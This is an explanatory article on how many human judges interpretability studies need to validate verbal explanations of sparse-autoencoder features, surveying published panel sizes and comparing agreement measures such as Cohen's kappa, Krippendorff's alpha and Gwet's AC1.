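# How many human judges are needed to validate an interpretability explanation

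## What does it mean for judges to validate an explanation?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers represent. Much of it produces short verbal explanations of single parts of a network, such as "this part responds to DNA sequences". Language models now write many of these explanations, and researchers often ask a few people whether they are right. Anyone who gives such a verdict is a judge, also called a rater, coder or annotator. An item is whatever is judged, such as one explanation or one text that goes with it. A panel is the group of judges whose verdicts on the same item a study combines.

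Psychologists and clinical researchers have long had to decide how far to trust the judgments of a few people, and most of their terms for this problem apply unchanged to interpretability.

### One feature and its label

Researchers first tried to explain neurons, the individual numbers in a network's activations, but this is hard because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To get around this, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They obtained 4,096 features from a layer with 512 neurons.

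Feature 2937 is inactive on most text. Its activation rises above zero on long uppercase strings of A, T, C and G, the letters that stand for nucleotides. The proposed label is "DNA". All ten texts the researchers drew at random from the feature's strongest activations were DNA sequences. When active, the feature also makes the model more likely to continue with fragments such as AGT and GCC, so the label fits both the text that activates the feature and the feature's effect on the model's output.

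An explanation that a feature responds to DNA sequences can be checked without a panel of judges. Bricken and colleagues wrote a formula for how much a string looks like a random draw from the four DNA letters, and its yes-or-no output correlated at 0.8 with the feature's activity. Where the two disagreed, the formula was usually wrong. For instance, it missed "TGG AGT" because of the space. But few features allow such a check. They mention text about fantasy games as a concept that no simple formula would capture, and for a label like that, someone has to read the texts and decide whether it fits.

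### The judges' task

Studies put this decision to judges in different ways. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, found that the most common task is rating. The judge sees a label next to the texts that activate the feature most strongly and grades how well the label summarizes them. Judges can also rate explanations that link what activates a feature to how it affects the output, as two researchers with SAE experience did for 40 features in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Neither researcher saw the other's ratings or the automatic scores that the ratings were meant to check.

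Rating a label against top examples is quick, but *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it measures only recall, meaning whether the label covers the inputs on which the neuron fires hardest. It doesn't test whether the neuron fires on everything the label covers. For example, "strings of capital letters" would fit every top example of the DNA feature, but a judge who saw only those examples could not find out whether the feature also fires on acronyms.

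A ready-made label can also influence the person who reads it. *DECODE* (2026) describes experts who could see machine-written explanations while they diagnosed features. One expert could find no concept in a feature's activating texts and borrowed "careful examination of records" from the machine's suggestions. The expert then went back to the texts and found that the label did not fit. Another expert read the suggestions before looking at any texts. A third reported that the suggestions had little influence.

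Judges who write the label themselves avoid that pull. In the scoring rubric from Bricken and colleagues, for example, the judge first forms an interpretation from the activating texts and the promoted tokens (words or pieces of words), then awards up to 14 points for confidence, consistency and specificity. When two judges write labels for the same feature, however, someone must decide whether "DNA" and "genetic code in capitals" are the same answer. The measured agreement depends on that decision, which can also be wrong. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) uses a language model to make it, sorting each pair of labels as same, compatible, different or uninformative.

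In a marking task, the judge doesn't need to know anything about the network. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers a concept and 15 images at a time and asked them to select the images that contained it. A computer then compared the marks with the neuron's activations, including weak ones. But workers make mistakes. Even on concepts as clear as "lizard", their marks differed from the dataset's labels about 13 percent of the time. If a concept appeared in one image out of a thousand, a worker with that error rate who went through all thousand would wrongly mark about 130 images and probably mark the right one. The researchers dealt with this partly by showing more of the images where the neuron was active and an image-recognition model detected the concept.

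In a prediction task, the judge reads the explanation and a new text, then says whether the feature will fire. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, asked five medical experts to do this for features from a medical search system, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The average of the five answers fell on the correct side for 27 of 30 passages. The judges need not be experts. *C²R* (2026) used three annotators with high-school-level English, who made 450 such predictions each, to check whether a language model could do the scoring in their place.

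Researchers can test claims about behaviour in a similar way, by amplifying a feature and seeing how the model's writing changes. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a human annotator read a description of the supposed effect, the model's ordinary output and the altered output, and marked whether the effect was there. A second annotator, working independently, agreed with the first on 93 percent of 191 outputs.

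Judges' answers in marking and prediction can be checked against the network's activations, which show whether the feature fired. When a judge rates a label four out of five, other judges may agree, but no recorded fact about the network makes four the correct answer.

The judge also has to know whether the label describes the feature's input (what makes it fire) or its output (what it does to the model's text). Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on words about cats and, when amplified, pushes the model towards "cute" and "lovely". The label "cats" describes the input well but not the output. Such mismatches are apparently usual. Among features for which they had reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 percent. Two judges who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about a label if one is thinking of the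 input and the other of the output.

### Judges, features and inputs

Each of these studies samples judges from all the people who might have served, features from the thousands in the SAE, and inputs from all the text or images that the network could process. A result that holds for these samples may not hold for other judges, features, or inputs.

The medical study shows how different the samples of judges, features and inputs can be. The judges were five clinicians who work with Doctolib, the company that employs the researchers. The features were 30 chosen at random from the 60 with the highest automatic interpretability scores. The inputs for each feature were 15 passages on which it fired and 15 on which it did not. Five other clinicians would plausibly have done about as well. But the result provides very little evidence about ordinary features, because Bouchacourt and Brison chose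 only from the highest-scoring ones, and adding more clinicians would not make the features more representative.

The number of inputs also limits what a study can show. The panel made no false positives, but it judged only 15 negative passages. A panel that wrongly said yes to 18 percent of all negative passages would still judge 15 of them without an error about one time in twenty. Which inputs a study picks matters as well. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest activations, and that their multiple meanings appear at weaker ones. They therefore divided each feature's range of activation into 11 equal bands and sampled evenly from all of them.

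Generalizability theory, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963, addresses this kind of problem. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* explains that its central notion is the universe of admissible observations, which is everything a decision maker would accept as a substitute for the observation in hand. If any competent clinician would have been acceptable, the five clinicians are a sample from a larger population, and the differences among them are a source of error to estimate. The five are fixed if only their opinion matters, since there is then no wider population of judges to generalise to.

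### The parts of a score

When judges give graded scores, a simple model shows where their differences come from. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set it out for clinical measurement, and it applies to explanations without change. Picture a table with one row per item and one column per judge. The score that judge j gives to item i is

xᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + cⱼ + vᵢⱼ

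where μ is the average score over all items and judges. The other three terms vary, and each has a variance, written σ².

| Term | Meaning | What its variance measures |
|---|---|---|
| rᵢ | How far item i's true value lies above or below the average | σ²(r): how much the items really differ |
| cⱼ | Judge j's leniency, the same for every item | σ²(c): how much judges differ in strictness |
| vᵢⱼ | What remains: judge j's particular view of item i, plus noise | σ²(v): how much judges differ about individual items once strictness is out of the way |

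If the average label scores 3 on a five-point scale and the label "DNA" has a true value of 4.5, its r is 1.5. A judge who is half a point generous gives it 5. A second judge, who is half a point strict, takes off another point because the label doesn't mention that the letters must be capitals, and gives it 3. Their scores differ by two points, one of which comes from the difference in leniency.

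The last term combines a judge's settled view of a label, such as the strict judge's complaint about capitals, with slips of attention. Only the settled view would come back if the same judge scored the label again next week. The two share a symbol here because a study in which every judge scores every item once cannot separate them.

When judges are the source of error, the "true value", μ + rᵢ, is only the average rating that item i would get from an unlimited number of judges of the same kind, and those judges could be wrong.

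The sizes of the three variances differ a great deal between tasks. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, crowd workers scored answers to two families of creativity tests. Differences in the raters' general strictness accounted for 26.6 percent of the variance in one family and 56.9 percent in the other, under the same scoring procedure. In a study of clinical teaching, *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, three raters observed each of 299 students on two occasions. Only about a quarter of the variance came from differences between students, while well over half came from the raters. Because each student had a different set of raters (a nested design), the raters' share combines leniency with disagreement about individual students. Separating the two requires a crossed design, in which the same judges score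 the same items.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far verdicts would repeat with other judges of the same kind. In the model it is a share of variance, the real differences between items divided by all the differences in the scores:

reliability of one judge's score = σ²(r) / [σ²(r) + σ²(c) + σ²(v)]

For the clinical students, the corresponding share for one rater on one occasion is about a quarter. Under this formula, reliability depends on the items as much as on the judges. If judges grade only excellent labels, σ²(r) shrinks towards zero and reliability drops sharply, even though the judges hardly differ. When only the ranking of items matters and every judge scores every item, σ²(c) drops out of the denominator, because a judge who is equally strict with every item doesn't change their order. For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers mostly use other coefficients, which correct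 for the agreement expected by chance.

Verdicts are valid to the extent that they measure what they are supposed to measure. Suppose a hundred judges see the texts that activate the cat feature, and all rate "cats" as a perfect account of what the feature does. Another hundred judges would give the same verdict, but it would be wrong as a description of how the feature affects the output. Testing validity requires evidence from outside the panel, such as recorded activations or the result of amplifying the feature. The 93 percent agreement between two annotators in *Many Are My Names* is evidence of reliability, while the 27 correct passages out of 30 in the medical study are evidence of validity, at least regarding when the feature fires. Validity requires some reliability, because verdicts that are mostly noise cannot measure anything well. But high reliability does not guarantee validity,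 and an explanation can be plausible to everyone who reads it without being faithful to what the network computes.

### Why the claim comes first

How many judges a study needs depends on what it wants to claim, because different claims lean on different parts of the model.

An existence claim needs one good case. Bricken and colleagues offer the DNA feature and three others as an "existence proof" that an SAE can find features with a single clear meaning, and they say they cherry-picked them. That is acceptable here because the claim doesn't generalise from a sample of features and depends only on how strong the evidence is for each case. For the DNA feature, most of that evidence comes from a formula. For a fantasy-games feature, the panel would need enough judges to make their average rating of that one feature reliable, counting both leniency and disagreement as error.

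A claim about the share of features that are interpretable depends directly on how lenient the judge is. The same researchers argue that the typical feature in their SAE is interpretable, which required a random sample. One of them scored 412 bands of activation across 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median for features was 12 out of 14, and they regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. A judge who was consistently two points stricter would have put the median at 10, still above the threshold of 8, but one who was five points stricter would have put it at 7. With a single judge, σ²(c) can't be estimated, so we can't tell from the scores which of these differences is more likely.

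Comparisons are more forgiving. Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods of explaining neurons in vision models, on 100 random neurons from each of two models and with two crowd workers per image. The best method's explanations correlated with the neurons' activations at 0.19 on average and the runner-up's at 0.16. Low as both figures are, the question was only which method is better. If the same judge scores explanations from two methods, subtracting one score from the other removes cⱼ altogether:

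x₁ⱼ − x₂ⱼ = (r₁ − r₂) + (v₁ⱼ − v₂ⱼ)

For the same reason, the gap that the single judge in *Towards Monosemanticity* found between features and neurons, a median of 12 against 0, is more reliable than the 12 alone. But subtracting one score from the other does not remove a judge's preference for one method's style of explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expert knowledge. If all crowd workers share that preference, it becomes part of r, the supposed true value, and hiring more of them would only give a more precise estimate that still includes the preference.

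## How many judges do interpretability studies use?

Usually only a handful of people check an interpretability explanation, and sometimes only one person does. Readers also learn more when judges work separately, because a joint verdict doesn't show how often they disagreed.

### A single blinded judge

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), one blinded judge, who was also an author of the paper, gave features a median score of 12 and neurons a median score of 0. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment.

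For each unit, meaning a feature or a neuron, the judge could award:

- up to 3 for confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the most active tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it
- 1 if some promoted tokens did not fit but the unit promoted them clearly less than the others
- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation was

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because a unit whose promoted tokens all fit has no misfits and so cannot earn the extra point for them. The median of 0 means that the judge could not form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. A score of 12 means that the judge formed a confident, specific hypothesis that fitted both the activating texts and the promoted tokens.

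The 412 scores are not independent, because the judge scored two or three bands of activation per unit on average. Only the 5 points for active tokens seem to depend on the band. The other points concern the unit as a whole, so they should barely change between bands. For a claim about the typical feature, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 162, the number of units, than to 412, and some of those units are neurons rather than features.

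The median of 12 describes only the 3,636 features left after an exclusion. Bricken and colleagues dropped 168 features that never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million. They report that almost none of the very rare features made sense.

The blinding probably worked only partly. A neuron that responds to Korean text, citations and HTTP requests looks different from a feature that responds to DNA, so an author who knew the hypothesis could often have guessed which kind of unit was on the screen. I doubt this explains a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale, and the features also did better than the neurons on two automatic tests.

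The human scores matter more where they conflict with an automatic test. As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the network's weights and trained an SAE on the result. When a language model predicted activations from explanations, features from the shuffled network got a higher median score than features from the real one, but the manual scores favoured the real network. The researchers explain this conflict well. Many of the shuffled network's features each fire on one particular token, which makes them trivial to predict. But readers have no evidence of whether another person's scores would also have favoured the real network.

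The paper describes the scoring as labour-intensive and gives this as the reason for the small sample. A second judge would have needed to score only forty units to show roughly how far two people's totals differ.

### Two judges and one verdict

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) used two judges but gives no information about disagreement between them. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the output of attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in a text to another. For each of 14 SAEs from three models, two authors "collectively inspected" 30 features, drawn at random from those that fired at least once in 100,000 inputs.

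The judges assessed whether a feature had a clear explanation. They looked at the 20 texts that activated it most, other texts from lower ranges of activation, and the feature's effect on the output. Their standard was fairly strict, such as requiring a pattern to hold in both all 20 top texts and the lower-activation texts.

"Collectively" could mean that the two judges discussed every feature together or that they divided the features between them. Either way, each feature has only one verdict, so nobody can calculate how often the judges would have disagreed. If they discussed every feature together, they could have measured their agreement with little extra work by writing down their own answers before talking.

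Kissane and colleagues found that, on average, 80 percent of features were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The figure ranged from 60 percent in layer 8 to 97 percent in three of the early layers. They also give 95 percent confidence intervals, which many studies do not. The interval for layer 8 is 41 to 77 percent.

These intervals reflect only the random selection of 30 features and are calculated as if every verdict were correct. Pooling the 360 features from all twelve layers would reduce this sampling error to about four percentage points on either side of 80 percent. It would not reduce an error in the judges' standard, because the same two people applied that standard in every layer. If another pair of judges had rejected one in ten of the features that these two accepted, the average would be 72 percent, well outside the pooled interval.

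Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their judges could be overconfident about a feature with several meanings or could miss an abstract pattern. But they describe no blinding and no control group for the ratings. Without neurons or random directions mixed in with the features, readers can't tell how often the two judges would see a clear pattern where there isn't one.

### Studies with separate verdicts

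Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did collect independent verdicts, usually from two judges per item, though the medical search study used five. The table below includes four of these studies.

Much larger panels are possible when the task is simple. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel describe a crowd study of vision models that Zimmermann led in 2023. Each participant saw images that strongly activated a unit of the network and images that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The explanation was a set of images rather than a sentence, and each question had a correct answer. About 30 people answered for each of 767 units from nine models.

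This cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit, but 30 answers give only a rough score for a single unit. If people can pick the right image 80 percent of the time, chance alone will often put the observed score anywhere between about 66 and 94 percent. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that with this noise, even a perfect predictor of each unit's interpretability would correlate with the human scores at only 0.82. Comparisons between models are much more reliable because each model's score averages over many units. For two of the models, for instance, the crowd judged 96 units each.

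| Study | Judges | Items | Judges per item | Hidden from the judges | Can agreement be calculated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | One author | 412 bands of activation from 162 features and neurons | 1 | Whether the unit was a feature or a neuron | No |
| 2023 crowd study described by Zimmermann and colleagues | Crowd workers | 767 units in vision models | About 30 | Which image activated the unit more | Yes |
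| Kissane and colleagues (2024) | Two authors | 30 features from each of 14 SAEs | One verdict per feature | No blinding described | No |
| Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) | Crowd workers | Images for 200 vision neurons | 2 per image | The neuron's activations | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Two researchers with SAE experience | 40 features | 2 | The other judge's ratings and the automatic scores | Yes |
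| Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) | Five clinicians | 30 passages | 5 | Whether the feature fired | Yes |
| *Many Are My Names* (2026) | Two annotators | 191 outputs | 2 | The other annotator's marks | Yes: 93 percent |

In both studies where agreement is impossible to calculate, the judges were evaluating a method from their own paper. They knew the material well, which helps with obscure features, but they also had a stake in the result. A second verdict from someone outside the team would be the obvious check on that.

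These seven studies are examples and not a random sample of the field, so they can't show how common each panel size is. A tally would also mix different tasks, and three judges may be plenty for one task but too few for another. Feldhus and Kopf list 19 studies that evaluated descriptions of parts of language models, and seven of them used human judges. Depending on the study, those judges rated correctness, preference, readability, whether a feature had one meaning or several, plausibility, or faithfulness.

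### How often researchers test explanations on people

The larger surveys cover neighbouring fields. The nearest is explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 of these had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract, and 16 of those were off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 (54 percent) included an actual test of the method with people. Those 128 are 0.7 percent of all the papers found.

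The 0.7 percent is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words like "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not before "study". A paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants" would have counted as untested. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) included "user study" in its search and analysed 220 user studies published by July 2022. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found 97 user studies in five years of nine leading conferences. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a survey of 300 papers from top AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. That rate seems more believable for such conferences, though it still leaves most methods untested on people.

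Of the 128 papers that passed the test, 13 did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Some relied on two or three experts. In many, participants were asked little more than whether they found the output explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse alternative.

Most of these studies make claims about users. Rong and colleagues sort user studies by whether they measure trust, understanding, usability, or how well people and AI perform together. Such a study needs enough users to represent the population it makes claims about. When people judge whether "DNA" is the right label for a feature, however, the claim is about the feature, and their judgments are used to measure it. Three judges could be enough for that if they are consistent and accurate, but they could hardly show how much the public trusts an explanation.

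### What studies disclose about their judges

Natural language processing has more detailed surveys of how studies use human judges. These surveys don't cover interpretability studies, but researchers often work in both fields, and both ask people to assess text that a language model wrote.

For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer texts written by AI systems. They checked each paper for 20 details needed to interpret or repeat the evaluation, such as the instructions, the judges' pay and the agreement between judges. Even a brief mention counted. More than half of the papers reported seven details or fewer, and none reported all 20.

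Seventy-seven percent of the papers gave the number of judges. Among these, the median was three, which was also the most common number (32 percent), followed by two (20 percent). The small panels in interpretability are therefore not unusual. However, these numbers count all the judges in a study, and three judges who divide the items among themselves give only one verdict per item. The median number of items was 170.

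Among papers with more than one judge, only 51 percent reported any measure of agreement between judges. This omission is stranger than a small panel, because wherever judges rated the same items, the researchers already had the data to calculate agreement. Mei and colleagues point out that an agreement measure can be unnecessary when judges settle their differences by discussion. But only around 30 percent of papers described any way of resolving disagreements, most commonly a majority vote. Among papers that described their judges, 13 percent used their own authors as judges.

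A second survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers a longer period. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On 72 tasks that people had coded by hand, the model matched the final human coding on 80 percent of entries, about as often as two people matched each other. Its errors make the survey unreliable for any single paper, but it should be adequate for broad patterns.

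Authors usually reported how they recruited the judges (90 percent of tasks) and how many items the judges saw (86 percent). They reported training for only 19 percent of tasks and made the full instructions available for 34 percent. Mei and colleagues found instructions in around half of the papers they reviewed, but they also counted partial descriptions. Some training may have gone unreported, but without these details, a reader who sees two judges disagree can't tell whether the items were hard or the judges understood the task differently.

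Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that, throughout the period, papers disclosed less when people evaluated a model's output than when they built a dataset. Researchers who build a dataset expect others to reuse the labels. Judging a machine-written explanation is more like evaluating output than building a dataset, so interpretability papers may well disclose less too, although nobody in this survey measured that.

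### Whether anyone justifies the number

A researcher can justify a sample size in several ways, including a limited budget or the practice of earlier studies. The most formal is a power analysis, in which the researcher chooses an effect size before collecting data and calculates how many observations the study needs to have a given chance, commonly 80 percent, of detecting an effect that large.

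Of the 220 user studies that Peters and Carman analysed, 194 (88 percent) included no justification for their sample size. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. The selection favoured larger studies, because Peters and Carman excluded any with five participants or fewer as too small to be valid. That rule would have excluded every panel in the table above except the crowds.

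Mei and colleagues found no power analysis in the 284 papers they examined, so the share of similar papers that include one is probably below about 1 percent.

The missing justification matters more when papers draw broad conclusions. Peters and Carman found that 150 of the 220 papers made claims about users or people in general, and 127 of those 150 gave no reason for their sample size. They also report no evidence that quantitative papers with broad claims had larger samples, but this result is weak. The broad papers did tend to have larger samples, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it passed the threshold when Peters and Carman left out papers that had not been peer reviewed.

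A standard power analysis would not be enough for studies in which people judge features, because it would typically treat the features as the sample and each verdict as fixed, much as Kissane and colleagues' confidence intervals do. To choose the number of judges as well as the number of features, a researcher needs an estimate of how much judges differ, both in leniency and in their views of individual features. Studies with a single judge, or with one joint verdict per feature, can't provide this estimate for later studies. A pilot in which two or three people separately judge the same few dozen features would provide a rough one.

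## How is agreement measured when judges give yes-or-no verdicts?

When two judges separately give yes-or-no verdicts on the same features, the results fit into a table with four cells. Suppose they judge 100 features. Both say yes to 45, both say no to 45, and they disagree on ten, with each judge saying yes to five that the other rejects. They give the same verdict on 90 features, so their percent agreement is 90%.

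Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two judges who tossed coins would agree on about half the features, and judges who said yes at random most of the time would agree even more often. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate that two people who each say yes to a random 90 percent of cases should agree on 82 percent of them by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²).

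Statisticians have proposed many corrections for this. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, mention an earlier comparison of 43 measures for unordered categories alone. The ones in common use have the same form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges agreed no more often than expected by chance. The coefficients differ in how they define chance.

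No agreement coefficient can make up for badly collected verdicts. Hayes and Krippendorff want judges to work independently, follow the same instructions, and be the kind of people other researchers could also find. They also want the items judged to be at least roughly a random sample of those the study is about.

### Kappa and alpha

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. To calculate expected agreement, he assumed that each judge keeps their own rate of saying yes but hands out the verdicts at random. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, then

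expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In the example both rates are 0.5, so expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

An older coefficient, Scott's pi, uses the average of the two judges' yes rates for both of them. It equals kappa only when the judges say yes equally often. Suppose two judges rate 100 features, both saying yes to 70, both saying no to 10 and disagreeing on 20. If each judge says yes to 10 of those 20, kappa and pi are both 0.375. If one judge says yes to all 20, pi stays at 0.375 but kappa rises to 0.41.

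Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa as a measure of reliability because a consistent difference in leniency between judges can raise the score, even though it is a form of unreliability. Their objection matters for interpretability, where readers want to know what verdict another judge would have given.

The study by Liu and colleagues shows a trace of this effect. Its two researchers also classified how each feature's input relates to its output, as "equivalent", "shift" (different meanings with an identifiable link) or "break" (no coherent link). They agreed on 70 percent of features, with a kappa of 0.576, which implies an expected chance agreement of 0.29. Two people who use three labels at the same rates will agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these two must have used the labels at different rates, and Scott's pi could not have been higher than 0.55. The difference between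 kappa and pi is small here, as it usually is.

For more than two judges, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is the share of judge pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Expected agreement for yes-or-no verdicts is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all verdicts that are yes.

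Suppose three judges rate 100 features. All three say yes to 80 and all three say no to 8. Two say yes to another 8, and one says yes to the last 4. On each of the 12 split features, one of the three pairs of judges agrees, so observed agreement is 0.88 + 0.12/3 = 0.92. The judges said yes in 260 of their 300 verdicts, so expected agreement is 0.77 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.65.

A paper could report this panel's agreement as 88 percent, the share of features with a unanimous verdict, or as 92 percent, the share of pairs of verdicts on the same feature that match. Unanimity becomes rarer as a panel grows, even if the judges are just as consistent, so only the pairwise figure allows a fair comparison between panels of different sizes.

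Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, the field in which researchers sort texts and images into categories. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Chance here means that someone has shuffled all the verdicts from all the judges and dealt them out again at random. For two judges and yes-or-no verdicts, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version:

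α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n_yes × n_no)

Here n is the total number of verdicts, d is the number of items on which the judges disagree, and n_yes and n_no are the numbers of yes and no verdicts. The 100 features have 200 verdicts, 100 of each kind, and ten disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 199 × 10 / (100 × 100) = 0.80.

In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people give the same verdict on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095.

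For two judges, Krippendorff's alpha is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size. It also works for any number of judges, even if some of them skipped items, and it can count near misses on a graded scale as smaller disagreements. It is therefore a sensible default for a study in which five specialists each judge only some of the features.

### The prevalence effect

The choice between kappa and alpha usually matters much less than the share of features that the judges accept. In all three cases below, two judges agree on 90 of 100 features. The table also includes AC1, a newer coefficient, and its last row shows how often one judge says no when the other does.

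| | Half accepted | Most accepted | Nearly all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes / split / both no | 45 / 10 / 45 | 85 / 10 / 5 | 90 / 10 / 0 |
| Percent agreement | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Expected agreement (kappa) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement when one judge says no | 90% | 50% | 0% |

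(The ten splits are divided evenly between the judges in each case.)

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in a 1990 paper, *High agreement but low kappa*, and many researchers now call it the kappa paradox. When both judges say yes to 90 percent of features, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance. That leaves 18 points for improvement, and these judges scored eight points above chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case like the right-hand column, where agreement is high but kappa is negative because the judges never agree on a no. If both judges accept every feature, kappa and alpha are undefined because their formulas divide zero by zero.

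Kappa is especially likely to mislead in interpretability studies, because their judges often accept most features. In Kissane and colleagues' study, the judges accepted from 60 percent of features in layer 8 to 97 percent in three early layers. Suppose two judges each give the right verdict on 95 percent of clear features and 95 percent of unclear ones, and make their mistakes independently. They would agree on 90.5 percent of features in every layer, but their kappa would be 0.80 in layer 8 and only 0.33 in those early layers. Comparing the two kappas would wrongly suggest that the judges had been less careful with the early layers.

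Still, the low kappa reflects a real problem with the judges' rejections. In the early layers, clear features are so common that only 37 percent of each judge's rejections would be correct, compared with about 93 percent in layer 8. A kappa of 0.33 should therefore worry researchers who want to examine the rejected features individually. It matters much less if they only want to estimate the share of clear features, since these judges would accept 92 percent when the true share is 97 percent.

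Percent agreement is hard to interpret without the rate of yes verdicts. The two annotators in *Many Are My Names* agreed on 93 percent of outputs. Their kappa would be 0.86 if each had marked the effect as present in half of the outputs, but 0.61 if each had marked it in 90 percent. Authors can avoid this ambiguity by reporting all four cells of the two-by-two table of verdicts, from which readers can calculate any agreement coefficient.

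Researchers can also choose a sample that mixes good and bad explanations. Liu and colleagues did this by drawing their 40 features from different layers and from the low, middle and high ranges of their automatic score. Such a sample better tests whether judges can tell good explanations from bad ones. But the resulting kappa depends on that mixture, and it would probably be lower in a random sample where most explanations were good.

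Balancing the sample after the judges have finished is riskier. In *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026), three linguists marked whether computer-generated speech contained particular kinds of error. The researchers then discarded clips until half of the remaining ones had the error, and calculated alpha on those. When choosing which clips to keep from the larger group, they favored those on which the linguists agreed. This almost certainly raised alpha, since it removed disagreements first.

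### The dispute over AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative that would not fall so sharply when one verdict dominates. He assumed that judges are sure about some items and toss a coin for the others, so that only the coin tosses produce agreement by chance. Nobody can observe which items those were. Gwet therefore estimated the share of items on which at least one judge guesses as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average rate of yes verdicts. Half of these guesses should lead to agreement, which gives

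expected agreement (AC1) = 2p(1 − p)

When judges accept 90 percent of features, the estimated share of guesses is 36 percent and expected agreement is 18 percent. If percent agreement is also 90 percent, AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. Expected agreement cannot exceed 50 percent under this formula, so AC1 usually stays close to percent agreement.

Supporters of AC1 argue that kappa relies on an unrealistic model of judges, which *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes as an "always guess" model. Two experts may say yes to most items because they correctly recognise that most deserve it, but kappa treats the resulting agreement as something that could have arisen by chance.

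*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, makes a similar case from clinical data. Four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88 to 100 percent of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. The pairs' kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1, while their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1. The two coefficients even rank the pairs differently, since the third pair scored clearly higher than the second on kappa but slightly lower on AC1.

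Vach and Gerke think AC1 is fundamentally flawed because its estimate of chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is how often two independent judges with the same rate of yes verdicts would *disagree*. As a result, AC1 rises as one verdict becomes more common, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In one of their examples, two judges each say yes to 90 percent of cases and never say no to the same one. They agree on 80 percent of cases, the lowest figure possible at those rates. Their kappa is −0.11, but their AC1 is 0.76.

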